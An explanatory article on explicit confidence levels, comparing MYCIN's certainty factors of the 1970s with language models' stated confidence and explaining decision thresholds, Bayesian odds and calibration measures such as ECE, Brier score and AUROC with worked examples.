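# Explicit confidence levels in expert systems and in language models

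## What a stated confidence is and how it is checked

A confidence level is a number or word that expresses how likely a conclusion is to be true. Expert systems, an early and commercially successful kind of artificial intelligence, attached such numbers to their rules and conclusions in the 1970s and 1980s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write one next to an answer when a user asks for it. The two kinds of program produce a figure such as "90%" in very different ways, and neither's figure deserves much trust until someone has compared it with what turned out to be true.

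### Two kinds of system

The builders of an expert system interview specialists, write down their knowledge as rules of the form "if these findings are present, conclude this", and add a general program that works out which rules fit a given case. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, a 1991 survey by Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, defines an expert system as one that performs about as well as a human expert, or better, within a specified field. Specialists seldom speak with certainty. The physicians who supplied rules for MYCIN, a program that advised on bacterial infections, used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers. So each rule needed a degree of strength, and the program needed a way to combine evidence for and against a hypothesis when several rules applied at once. A confidence number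 in an expert system therefore usually starts as a person's judgement, which the program then uses in its calculations.

Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing its rules. The model picks up patterns from those examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how it then generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. It selects one, appends it and repeats the process. After "The study found that," it might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%, with smaller probabilities for thousands of other tokens. A model fresh from this training only continues the text it is given (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). In post-training, developers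 teach it to answer by having it imitate good responses, then rewarding the responses that people prefer and, in fields like mathematics and programming, the ones that pass an automatic check.

A language model's confidence can mean either a token probability or a stated confidence. A token probability is the chance that the model produces a given piece of text. It differs from the chance that an answer is true, partly because one true answer can be worded in many ways. A stated confidence is a figure the model writes as part of its output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes that output as a sequence of reasoning, answer and confidence, so the model writes "90%" by the same token-by-token process that wrote the answer. The figure need not match the token probabilities or the share of answers that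 are right. Stated confidence is convenient because it takes a single response and no access to the model's internals, but it depends on post-training. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses base models and leaves out the plain form of stated confidence, because early trials confirmed that base models do it poorly unless they are trained for it.

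### What the number is for

A stated confidence is most directly useful for choosing an action. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a possible infection with no further tests available, and missing a real infection is nine times as bad as treating someone who does not have one. Count each unnecessary treatment as one unit of harm and each missed infection as nine. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of infection, about ten are infected, so treating nobody causes 10 × 9 = 90 units of harm and treating everybody causes 90 × 1 = 90. At a 20% chance, treating nobody causes 180 units and treating everybody causes 80. At 5%, the figures are 45 and 95. The doctor should therefore treat when the chance of infection is above 10% and withhold treatment when it is below.

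Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the general rule, which goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. If *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not, treatment is the better choice when $pB > (1-p)H$, which puts the threshold at

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

A ratio of nine gives 1/10.

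A ranking of diagnoses is not enough to make this decision. Suppose a program lists a viral illness first and a bacterial infection second. The doctor should treat the infection if its probability is 12% but not if it is 2%, and the list is the same in both cases. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) make the same point about cancer risks in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. If every predicted risk is divided by ten, the patients stay in the same order, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he should have.

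Confidence also helps in deciding when to stop and find out more. An unsure doctor can order a test or call a colleague. For a language model, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues list looking up documents, using a tool, reasoning for longer, or declining to answer. The same threshold arithmetic applies: if the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, and declining to answer carries no penalty, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. But a model that states its confidence does not necessarily act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of test questions. The models failed to abstain as the penalty rose, even though the quality of their stated confidence held steady.

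Numbers also let people combine evidence from different sources. Probability theory has a rule for combining probabilities, but there is no rule for combining "suggests" from the laboratory with "lends credence to" from the bedside. Readers also disagree about what such words mean. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, calls verbal expressions of uncertainty inevitably ambiguous unless they come with a numerical definition. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people. Their interpretations matched an agreed scale of meanings more closely when they saw a number, either alone or beside a word, than when they saw only the word. They also distinguished low from high probabilities better when they saw a number.

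The remaining reason is that someone who doubts a conclusion can audit the figure behind it by asking who supplied it and testing it against records. This works only if the figure measures one thing. Critics of MYCIN complained that its rules "buried" costs in their numbers, and the developers acknowledge in their chapter that most of the numbers combined how probable a conclusion was with how much it mattered. For instance, a rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* partly because that organism is aggressive and hard to treat. If such a number is used in the threshold formula, the danger is counted twice, once in the supposed probability and once in *B*. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against the same kind of double counting when they require the model's probabilities and outcomes to be independent.

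### Odds and the weight of evidence

A probability of 5% can also take the form of odds, 5 to 95 or 1 to 19, which set the chance that a hypothesis is true against the chance that it is false. To get back to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both: 1/20 is 5%. Odds are handy because they turn Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, into one multiplication:

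$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose 5% of patients with a certain complaint have an infection, and a test is positive in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/10 = 8, which raises the odds of infection from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are infected and 40 of them test positive, while 95 of the 950 uninfected patients also test positive, so 40 of the 135 who test positive are infected. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, which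 lowers the probability to about 1%.

The likelihood ratio measures a belief update, and the posterior is the resulting level of belief. The two are easy to confuse. This test result has a likelihood ratio of 8 for every patient, but it raises a 5% probability to 30% and a 50% probability to 89%.

With the threshold at 10%, the test is worth doing for the patient at 5%, because a positive result would lead to treatment and a negative one would not. For some other patients, neither result would change the decision. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) set two limits. They withhold treatment below the lower limit, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For this test, the limits are about 1.4% and 33%. Below 1.4%, even a positive result leaves the patient under the treatment threshold, and above 33%, even a negative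 result leaves the patient over it. These figures leave out the test's own cost and risk, and the range is narrower for a painful or expensive test.

The likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the patient is infected, the result of one test must not help predict the result of the other. Two independent positives with a ratio of 8 each take the odds from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of 77%. If the second "test" just reads the same contaminated sample again, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 30%. Real evidence often lies somewhere between these cases. Assuming independence is still tempting because it reduces the number of probabilities a program needs. Henrion and colleagues give formulas for this number in a Bayesian diagnostic program. With ten possible diseases and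 ten findings, and any combination of diseases allowed, the program needs more than a million conditional probabilities. If each patient has exactly one disease and the findings are conditionally independent, it needs only 100, plus nine prior probabilities.

The priors can come from records or from judgement. Henrion and colleagues set out a view in which a probability is a person's degree of belief given what they know, so we should speak of an expert's probability rather than *the* probability. This lets an expert estimate the probability of an event for which no statistics exist, but it also raises the question of how anyone could show that the estimate was wrong.

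### Checking confidence against outcomes

Only a collection of cases can show that a stated confidence is wrong. A patient given a 30% chance of infection either has the infection or does not, and 30% is compatible with both. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) quotes a software vendor as saying that confidence rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer".

Stated confidence can be checked over a collection of answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If it is perfect, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers on language models mostly report three measures.

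Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is computed without bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

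Suppose a model gives ten answers 90% confidence and another ten 60%, and six in each group are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30 in the 90% group and matches it in the 60% group, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier total at 90% and 0.16 at 60%, while each wrong answer adds 0.81 and 0.36 respectively. The total is 5.7, and dividing by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.285. For AUROC, each of the twelve right answers is paired with each of the eight wrong ones, making 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs and the lower in 24, and the other 48 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (24 + 48/2)/96 = 0.5, which means the model's confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

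If the model instead gives every answer 60% confidence, ECE drops to zero because 60% of the answers are right, but AUROC stays at 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) cautions against relying on ECE alone for this reason. The table adds two more ways of assigning confidence to twenty answers, of which twelve are right.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to ten (six right), 60% to ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
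| 60% to all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% to ten (nine right), 30% to ten (three right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% to ten (nine right), 90% to ten (three right) | 0.345 | 0.334 | 0.81 |

The bottom row has the same AUROC as the row above it but the worst Brier score in the table. As with the cancer risks divided by ten, the order is good but the numbers are useless for a threshold, here because they are too high rather than too low.

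The Brier score reflects both faults, as the Murphy decomposition shows. Ignoring small differences in confidence within each group, the score equals reliability minus resolution plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. When 60% of answers are right, the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is then 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285 in the first row of the table and 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15 in the third.

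The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *c*, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. Some developers now base training rewards on the Brier score because of this property.

A language model's stated confidence can have a low ECE because it stays close to the model's average accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right: calibrated stated confidence, a probe of the model's internal state, and a consensus measure drawn from its behaviour. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.037 against 0.070 for consensus, but consensus had twice the resolution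 and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The ECE of stated confidence was low because it stayed near the base rate, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never rose above 50%. Choosing the signal with the lowest ECE would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

ECE has other weaknesses. It changes with the number of bins, as *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out. On the same 842 questions, stated confidence has a lower ECE than the internal probe by 0.037 to 0.050 with fifteen bins, but the two nearly tie with ten. A variant called smooth ECE avoids the arbitrary choice of bins by using a smoothed curve, but it still doesn't measure discrimination. Averages can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of question, because overconfidence on one kind can cancel underconfidence on another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports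 a model whose ECE on Portuguese requests was 0.045 overall and 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Such breakdowns call for some caution, because the audit included groups of as few as 30 items, and 30 items spread over fifteen bins will show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance alone.

Comparing models by their Brier scores also requires care. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves that, under conditions most models meet, higher accuracy improves the Brier score even when the confidence behaviour is identical. For example, if two models give 90% confidence for every answer, the one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.33 and the one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.17 (lower is better), although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

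A model's confidence may be well calibrated and discriminate well without reflecting what the model knows. Obscure questions tend to get wrong answers, so a confidence that tracked only how hard a question looked would do well on most tests. To remove this advantage, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues compared saved versions of one model from different points in its training and kept only the questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. Both versions face the same question, so its difficulty can't show which of them answered correctly. They tested Marin 8B, an open model, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On the full set, a confidence computed from the probability of the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.886, nearly equal to the 0.890 of an estimator that the researchers had trained on the saved versions. On the questions where the versions differed, the answer-probability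 confidence fell to 0.760 and the trained estimator to 0.825.

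## 1972 to 1977: MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with serious bacterial infections. Researchers from Stanford's medical school and computer science department started work on it in 1972. It had 200 rules by 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. MYCIN used certainty factors (CFs), numbers from −1 to +1 that express how strongly evidence supports or undermines a conclusion. According to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, CFs later became the standard way of handling uncertainty in rule-based systems.

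Physicians often have to choose an antibiotic before they know what they are treating. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very ill patient may not be able to wait. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter by the program's developers, divides the choice into four decisions: whether the patient has an infection that needs treatment, which organisms could be causing it, which drugs might work against them, and which of those drugs suits the patient. Early on, the only clues to the organism may be its shape, its reaction to a stain, whether it grows without oxygen, and the patient's history. A 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti suggested that physicians needed help. A panel of experts reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antibiotics and similar drugs, and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

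MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as finding out whether any organism requires treatment. It looks up the rules that could settle the question, then the rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. It prompts the physician for laboratory results and for anything the rules cannot supply. Since one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, the program has to carry uncertainty about an early finding through to its recommendation.

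### Why the developers gave up on probabilities

DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, did not need numerical confidence levels. Its rules held without exception, and its developers had arranged them so that contradictory evidence never came up. They found no such arrangement for infectious disease, where several rules could apply to the same organism, some giving evidence for it and some against. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that MYCIN therefore had to try every rule about a hypothesis and add up the evidence, whereas DENDRAL could rely on the order of its rules.

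The developers first planned to use weights between 0 and 1 and combine them with Bayes' theorem, as most medical diagnosis programs did at the time. *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975) argues against this plan. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan wrote the paper with Edward Shortliffe, a medical student whose dissertation on MYCIN became the book *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976). A full Bayesian analysis needs the priors and the very large set of conditional probabilities described in the previous section, and most of those figures did not exist. Specialists could instead supply a rule and a sense of how strong it was. The developers also wanted specialists to be able to add or correct one rule without reworking the others, and some of them preferred to ask for one number per rule even though a method that needed two or more was sounder.

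This was mainly an objection to the shortage of data, and MYCIN did use probabilities where records existed. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a rule that lists drugs for *Pseudomonas* infections, each with the probability that a *Pseudomonas* sample from Stanford Hospital would respond to it in a laboratory test, such as 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. Another hospital could replace these numbers with its own. A few diagnostic rules also used numbers from published studies, including a rule that related the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. Most of the diagnostic numbers had no such records behind them but were written in the same way.

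Shortliffe and Buchanan's second reason came from questioning an expert about one rule. The rule assigns a strength of 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism is a streptococcus if it is gram-positive (it keeps the colour of a standard stain), is round, and grows in chains. The developers obtained such numbers by asking experts how certain they were of a conclusion "on a scale of 1 to 10". The expert accepted 0.7 for streptococcus. But if 0.7 is a probability, the same findings must give a probability of 0.3 that the organism is something else, and the expert did not accept that. In the expert's view, the findings supported streptococcus and none of them counted against it.

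The refusal makes sense if 0.7 measures a change in belief. Findings that raise the probability of streptococcus must lower the probability of everything else, so they cannot also support "not streptococcus" to a degree of 0.3. The refusal is a mistake if 0.7 is the resulting level of belief, because a 70% chance of streptococcus leaves 30% for other organisms. The developers treated 0.7 as a change, but they had asked the expert how certain the conclusion was, which most people would take as a question about the level.

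### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's dissertation committee, urged him to relate the new numbers to ordinary probability. The definitions that followed start from the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, $P(h)$, and its probability afterwards, $P(h|e)$. If the evidence raises the probability, it produces a measure of belief:

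$$MB = \frac{P(h|e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

If the evidence lowers the probability, it produces a measure of disbelief:

$$MD = \frac{P(h) - P(h|e)}{P(h)}$$

In each case the other measure is zero. The certainty factor is the difference between them:

$$CF = MB - MD$$

The measure of belief is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and the measure of disbelief is the share of the existing probability that it removes. In the test from the previous section, a positive result raises the probability of infection from 5% to about 30%. The probability could have risen by 95 points and rose by about 25, so the CF is 0.26. A negative result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.2%. It could have fallen by only 5 points and fell by about 3.8, so the CF is −0.77.

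These definitions give the expert what he wanted. Suppose the probability of streptococcus is 10% before the findings. A CF of 0.7 removes 70% of the doubt and raises the probability to 73%. The probability of "not streptococcus" falls by 70%, from 90% to 27%, so its CF is −0.7. The two certainty factors always add up to 0, whereas the two probabilities add up to 1. For yes-or-no questions, MYCIN therefore stored one number for "yes" and reversed its sign for "no".

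But the experts never supplied $P(h)$ or $P(h|e)$. They supplied the 0.7 directly, and the formulas described what it was supposed to mean. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* argues that the priors can be left out because, when there are many possible organisms, each has a small prior, which makes the CF nearly equal to $P(h|e)$. For example, evidence that raises an organism's probability from 2% to 70% has a CF of 0.69, so an expert who gave $P(h|e)$ instead of the CF would do little harm. The chapter concedes that this argument fails for yes-or-no questions, to which MYCIN applied the same model, because one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%. Evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 70% has a CF of only 0.4. Barclay Adams in 1976, and David Heckerman later, examined in detail how far certainty factors were consistent with probability theory.

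Suppes also asked whether the developers were trying to model how physicians think or how they ought to think. They said they were doing neither. They wanted a program whose decisions were as good as an expert's and made sense to physicians, and they defended the model largely by citing how well the program performed.

### Combining the numbers

When two rules support the same hypothesis, MYCIN lets the second remove its share of the doubt that the first has left:

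$$MB = MB_1 + MB_2(1 - MB_1)$$

Suppose the rules have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2. The first leaves 0.7 of the doubt and the second removes a fifth of that, so the total belief is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Disbelief builds up separately by the same formula. If a third rule counts against the hypothesis with a strength of 0.1, the original version of MYCIN subtracts it, giving a CF of 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34.

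A rule's conditions may also be uncertain. If a rule requires several conditions at once, MYCIN takes the lowest of their certainty factors. If any one of several conditions is enough, it takes the highest. It then multiplies the result by the rule's own certainty factor. In Shortliffe's example, a rule concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that a gram-negative, rod-shaped, aerobic organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The gram stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly likely (0.8) and the need for oxygen less so (0.6). The lowest figure is 0.6, so the conclusion receives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

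When conditions are joined by "and", MYCIN uses the lowest figure, which is generous. If the 0.8 and 0.6 were probabilities, the chance that both conditions held could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how often they occurred together, and MYCIN uses the top of that range. For "or", the chance that at least one condition held could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and MYCIN uses the bottom of that range.

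Multiplication weakens a conclusion at every step of a chain. If three rules with strengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 lead from one finding to a conclusion, the conclusion gets a certainty factor of at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, even when the finding is certain. Jerry Wallis, who worked on a later Stanford program, used this to reduce the number of questions his program asked. The program did not pursue a path if the product along it could not reach 0.2.

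Physicians could attach their own certainty to an answer by typing a whole number from −10 to 10 after it, which MYCIN divided by ten. If they gave no number, MYCIN treated the answer as certain. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a consultation in which a physician who suspects that an organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract types "GI (6)". Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were simpler to enter and discouraged users from comparing them with probabilities. In one of his examples, a user who is asked whether an organism grows in clumps, chains or pairs answers 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and −8 for pairs, which gives the program much more information than "unknown" would.

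MYCIN uses these answers in the same arithmetic as the experts' rules. If an organism is certainly gram-positive and round, and the user gives 3 for chains, the streptococcus rule produces a certainty factor of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the user gives 2, the rule does not apply, because MYCIN treats a condition as unmet unless its certainty factor is above 0.2.

The developers chose this cutoff by trial, and it has no basis in the definitions of belief and disbelief. They meant it to save effort. Without it, slight evidence for a rule's first condition would lead the program to test the other conditions, perhaps asking the physician more questions, even though the lowest figure among the conditions could not exceed 0.2 and the rule would contribute little. The developers later discussed letting individual rules set their own cutoffs but never implemented this.

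The cutoff may also have influenced the numbers experts chose. The certainty factors in MYCIN's rules cluster around 0.8 and 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that experts used 0.8 for strong associations because it seemed less binding than 0.9, and 0.2 for weak ones because it was about the smallest value that could get a conclusion past the cutoff. Few rules have negative numbers, which the developers attributed to a natural tendency to state evidence positively.

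The combined certainty also depended on how an expert divided knowledge into rules. Suppose any of three findings supports a diagnosis with a strength of 0.5, and a patient has all three. Three separate rules raise the certainty to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A single rule that accepts any of the three findings uses the highest certainty factor among them and produces 0.5. The developers encouraged experts to write separate rules, and they noticed that the combined figure might be very different from the one an expert would give for all the findings together. They could have changed the program to avoid this, but did not because they never saw a clear need.

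### The revision of about 1977

Subtracting disbelief from belief created a more serious problem. Suppose eight or nine rules support a hypothesis with strengths between 0.4 and 0.8. Their combined measure of belief is about 0.999. If one rule then counts against the hypothesis with a strength of 0.8, the CF drops to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the cutoff, so the program treats the hypothesis as unknown despite all the rules supporting it. The developers report that this sometimes led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions.

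The cause is that belief can never exceed 1. Once it is close to 1, further support adds almost nothing to it, while a contrary rule still takes away its full strength. Bill van Melle changed the formula for evidence that points in opposite directions. If *X* and *Y* are certainty factors with opposite signs, the new result is

$$CF = \frac{X + Y}{1 - \min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

In the example, the numerator is still 0.199, but the denominator is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the CF is just over 0.99. The contrary rule now has hardly any effect. In the earlier case of 0.44 against 0.1, the CF rises only from 0.34 to 0.38. The formula for rules that agree did not change.

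The revision also let MYCIN store a single number for each hypothesis. When MYCIN used subtraction, it had to store belief and disbelief separately until the end, because a running total would have depended on the order of the rules. For example, with two supporting rules of 0.6 and 0.5 and a contrary rule of 0.4, a running total goes from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.4 if the contrary rule comes last, but from 0.6 to 0.2 to 0.6 if it comes second. The new formula gives 0.67 in both cases. From about 1977, the developers used the new formula in every system they built with EMYCIN, a general version of the program that others could fill with rules for different fields.

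Van Melle's formula did not change how quickly weak evidence adds up. The table shows the resulting CF when all the rules agree and have the same strength.

| Strength of each rule | 2 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

Ten rules with certainty factors of 0.3, each shown on screen as "weakly suggestive evidence", together produce near certainty. That may be right if the rules describe ten separate clues, but it is wrong if they describe the same clue in ten ways. The developers considered adding damping factors for fields where this mattered, but built none because the problem never became serious in infectious disease, where often only one rule bears on a conclusion.

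### The argument over small numbers

In February and March 1976, members of the project argued by email about what the numbers meant. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints the messages in full. Victor Yu, a physician who was writing the rules for meningitis, wanted the program to gather many small signs and then decide whether together they justified treating for an organism, as clinicians do. He gave these signs certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and so on. A sign at 0.1 could not get an organism past the cutoff by itself, but several together could.

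Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, had found that a certainty factor above 0.2 could change by as much as 0.2 without affecting which rules succeeded. Below that cutoff, small differences could determine whether a rule succeeded. Two signs at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the cutoff, but if one of them is 0.15 they combine to 0.235 and pass. Clancey wrote that the team had "no sure intuition" about how a 0.05 differed from a 0.1 in its effect on the program. He also asked how something could be evidence if the program's own definition classed it as unknown.

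According to Carli Scott, the project's first full-time employee, Yu set his scale by adjusting the numbers of various rules until they worked as he wanted with the cutoff and the combining formula. After that he kept the scale fixed, and if the program gave a bad answer he looked for missing information instead of changing a number. This was more disciplined than tuning each rule to get the right result, but it meant that a 0.1 from Yu measured how far a sign should count towards a decision to treat in a program with a cutoff of 0.2. With a different cutoff, the same medical opinion would have needed a different number, and Yu said he could easily adjust the numbers.

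Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that precision was worth pursuing. She wrote that medical science might not be exact enough to distinguish 0.175 from 0.2, and that specialists on the East Coast might reject numbers that Stanford's specialists had agreed on. She warned that "by defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement", and preferred to treat the numbers as a rough, commonsense guide to how valid a rule was. Yu replied that inviting disagreement was an advantage, because the program dealt with human lives and the team needed to know if a physician elsewhere had data that contradicted a number. Aikins also worried that this work took time away from adding medical knowledge. Yu responded by referring her to the Bible passage about the man who built his house on sand.

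Yu had the stronger argument in this exchange. Without an agreed meaning, a number is hard to dispute but also impossible to correct. His reference points defined how strong a sign had to be to receive a given number, so other physicians could criticize the numbers. The reference points did not show how often patients with those signs turned out to have the infection.

Clancey ended the exchange with a memo in which he worked out his objection, using three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain and the presence of many clouds each support rain with a strength of 0.1, while summer counts against it with a strength of 0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula of the time gives 0.19 − 0.9 = −0.71, a strong conclusion that it will stay dry. Clancey's judgement was +0.5. He didn't expect clouds or a forecast of rain in summer, so he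 took them far more seriously then than in winter.

Van Melle's revision gives −0.88, which is even further from Clancey's judgement. The fault lies in the rules, because how strongly the clouds count as evidence depends on the season, and a formula that uses only the numbers cannot account for this. In the terms of the previous section, the evidence is not conditionally independent. Shortliffe had already written in his dissertation that evidence of this kind must go into a single rule. Clancey admitted that he had read this several times over the past year without appreciating it, and suspected that most of the team had done the same. He proposed a test in which an expert judges two rules with the same certainty factor, each in combination with the same third rule. If the two pairs deserve different numbers, the rules are not independent and need to be rewritten.

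The memo also changed Clancey's mind about Yu's rules. He now thought a sign with a very small number might be more likely than others to stand alone, because a sign that became important in combination would probably have been given a larger number. He still wondered how evidence too weak to support a conclusion could be definite enough to sort into 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

MYCIN's developers had decided against using probability theory partly because nobody had data on how findings occur together. Certainty factors spared them from collecting that data, but the combining formula agreed with probability theory only if the findings were independent. The developers therefore still depended on an assumption about how findings occur together, and experts had to write their rules so that it held. In January 1976, Shortliffe described several of these limits in an internal memo with five alternative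 models. He recommended careful consideration of one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making good decisions.

### What a single certainty factor contained

As the previous section explained, most certainty factors mixed how probable a conclusion was with how much it mattered. In some rules, this was deliberate. One rule applies only if the program has already inferred that *Pseudomonas* may be in the blood. If the patient also has a typical skin lesion, the rule adds strong support (0.8). *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists the danger of leaving *Pseudomonas* untreated among the reasons for having rules of this form. Because the lesion is also real evidence for the organism, a reader can't tell how much of the 0.8 reflects the lesion and how much reflects the danger.

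The developers acknowledge a third ingredient, which is how "flaky" the rule is. A CF of 0.2 could mean that the findings raise the probability by a fairly exact 20%, or that the expert saw some connection between the findings and the conclusion but was only 20% sure of it. An expert who was 90% certain that a rule's strength was 0.5 had nowhere to record the 90%.

MYCIN's certainty factors are very hard to check. If a rule with a strength of 0.2 turns out to raise the probability of an infection by 40 points, the expert may have misjudged the evidence, or may have judged it well but been unsure of the rule. Patient records could show that the number differs from the observed frequency, but not that the expert was wrong.

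### What the physician saw

MYCIN turned certainty factors into words when it explained a rule. It described a strength of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive evidence", and below 0.4 as "weakly suggestive evidence", usually with the number in brackets. These phrases resemble the language the experts had originally used. A physician who asked why the program had asked a question would see the current rule in this form, and could keep asking why to follow the reasoning back to the main goal.

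MYCIN's final advice did not include certainty factors. In van Melle's sample consultation, the program lists four possible identities for an organism in the patient's blood, among them *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and recommends gentamicin, which covers all four. According to its introduction, the list includes organisms that are very likely and others that are less likely but would make a difference to the treatment, but it does not mark which are which. Shortliffe and Buchanan saw no need to quote a final degree of certainty, because the program used the numbers to compare hypotheses.

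To draw up the list, MYCIN ranked the organisms by certainty factor and cut the ranking at its largest gap. This method does not require knowing what 0.7 means in absolute terms, and it leaves no place for the treatment threshold described in the previous section. Keeping an unlikely but deadly organism on the list meant raising its certainty factor, which helps explain why the experts' numbers reflected more than probability. The developers accepted that their method suited this task better than some others. They wrote that if MYCIN had been required to name a single diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the best one would have the highest certainty factor.

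Physicians who wanted the numbers could ask for them. In another of van Melle's examples, a user asks whether an organism is a streptococcus. The program answers no and lists the identities it is considering, with *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.4 and several others below them. An organism can have only one identity, but the first three figures add up to 1.84, so they cannot be probabilities. They do not fit the developers' definition of a certainty factor either, which implies that the positive CFs of competing hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. By early 1976 Shortliffe had noticed the problem, and he wrote in an internal memo that the team would "often find that this rule is broken".

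## 1974 to 1985: other ways of grading belief in expert systems

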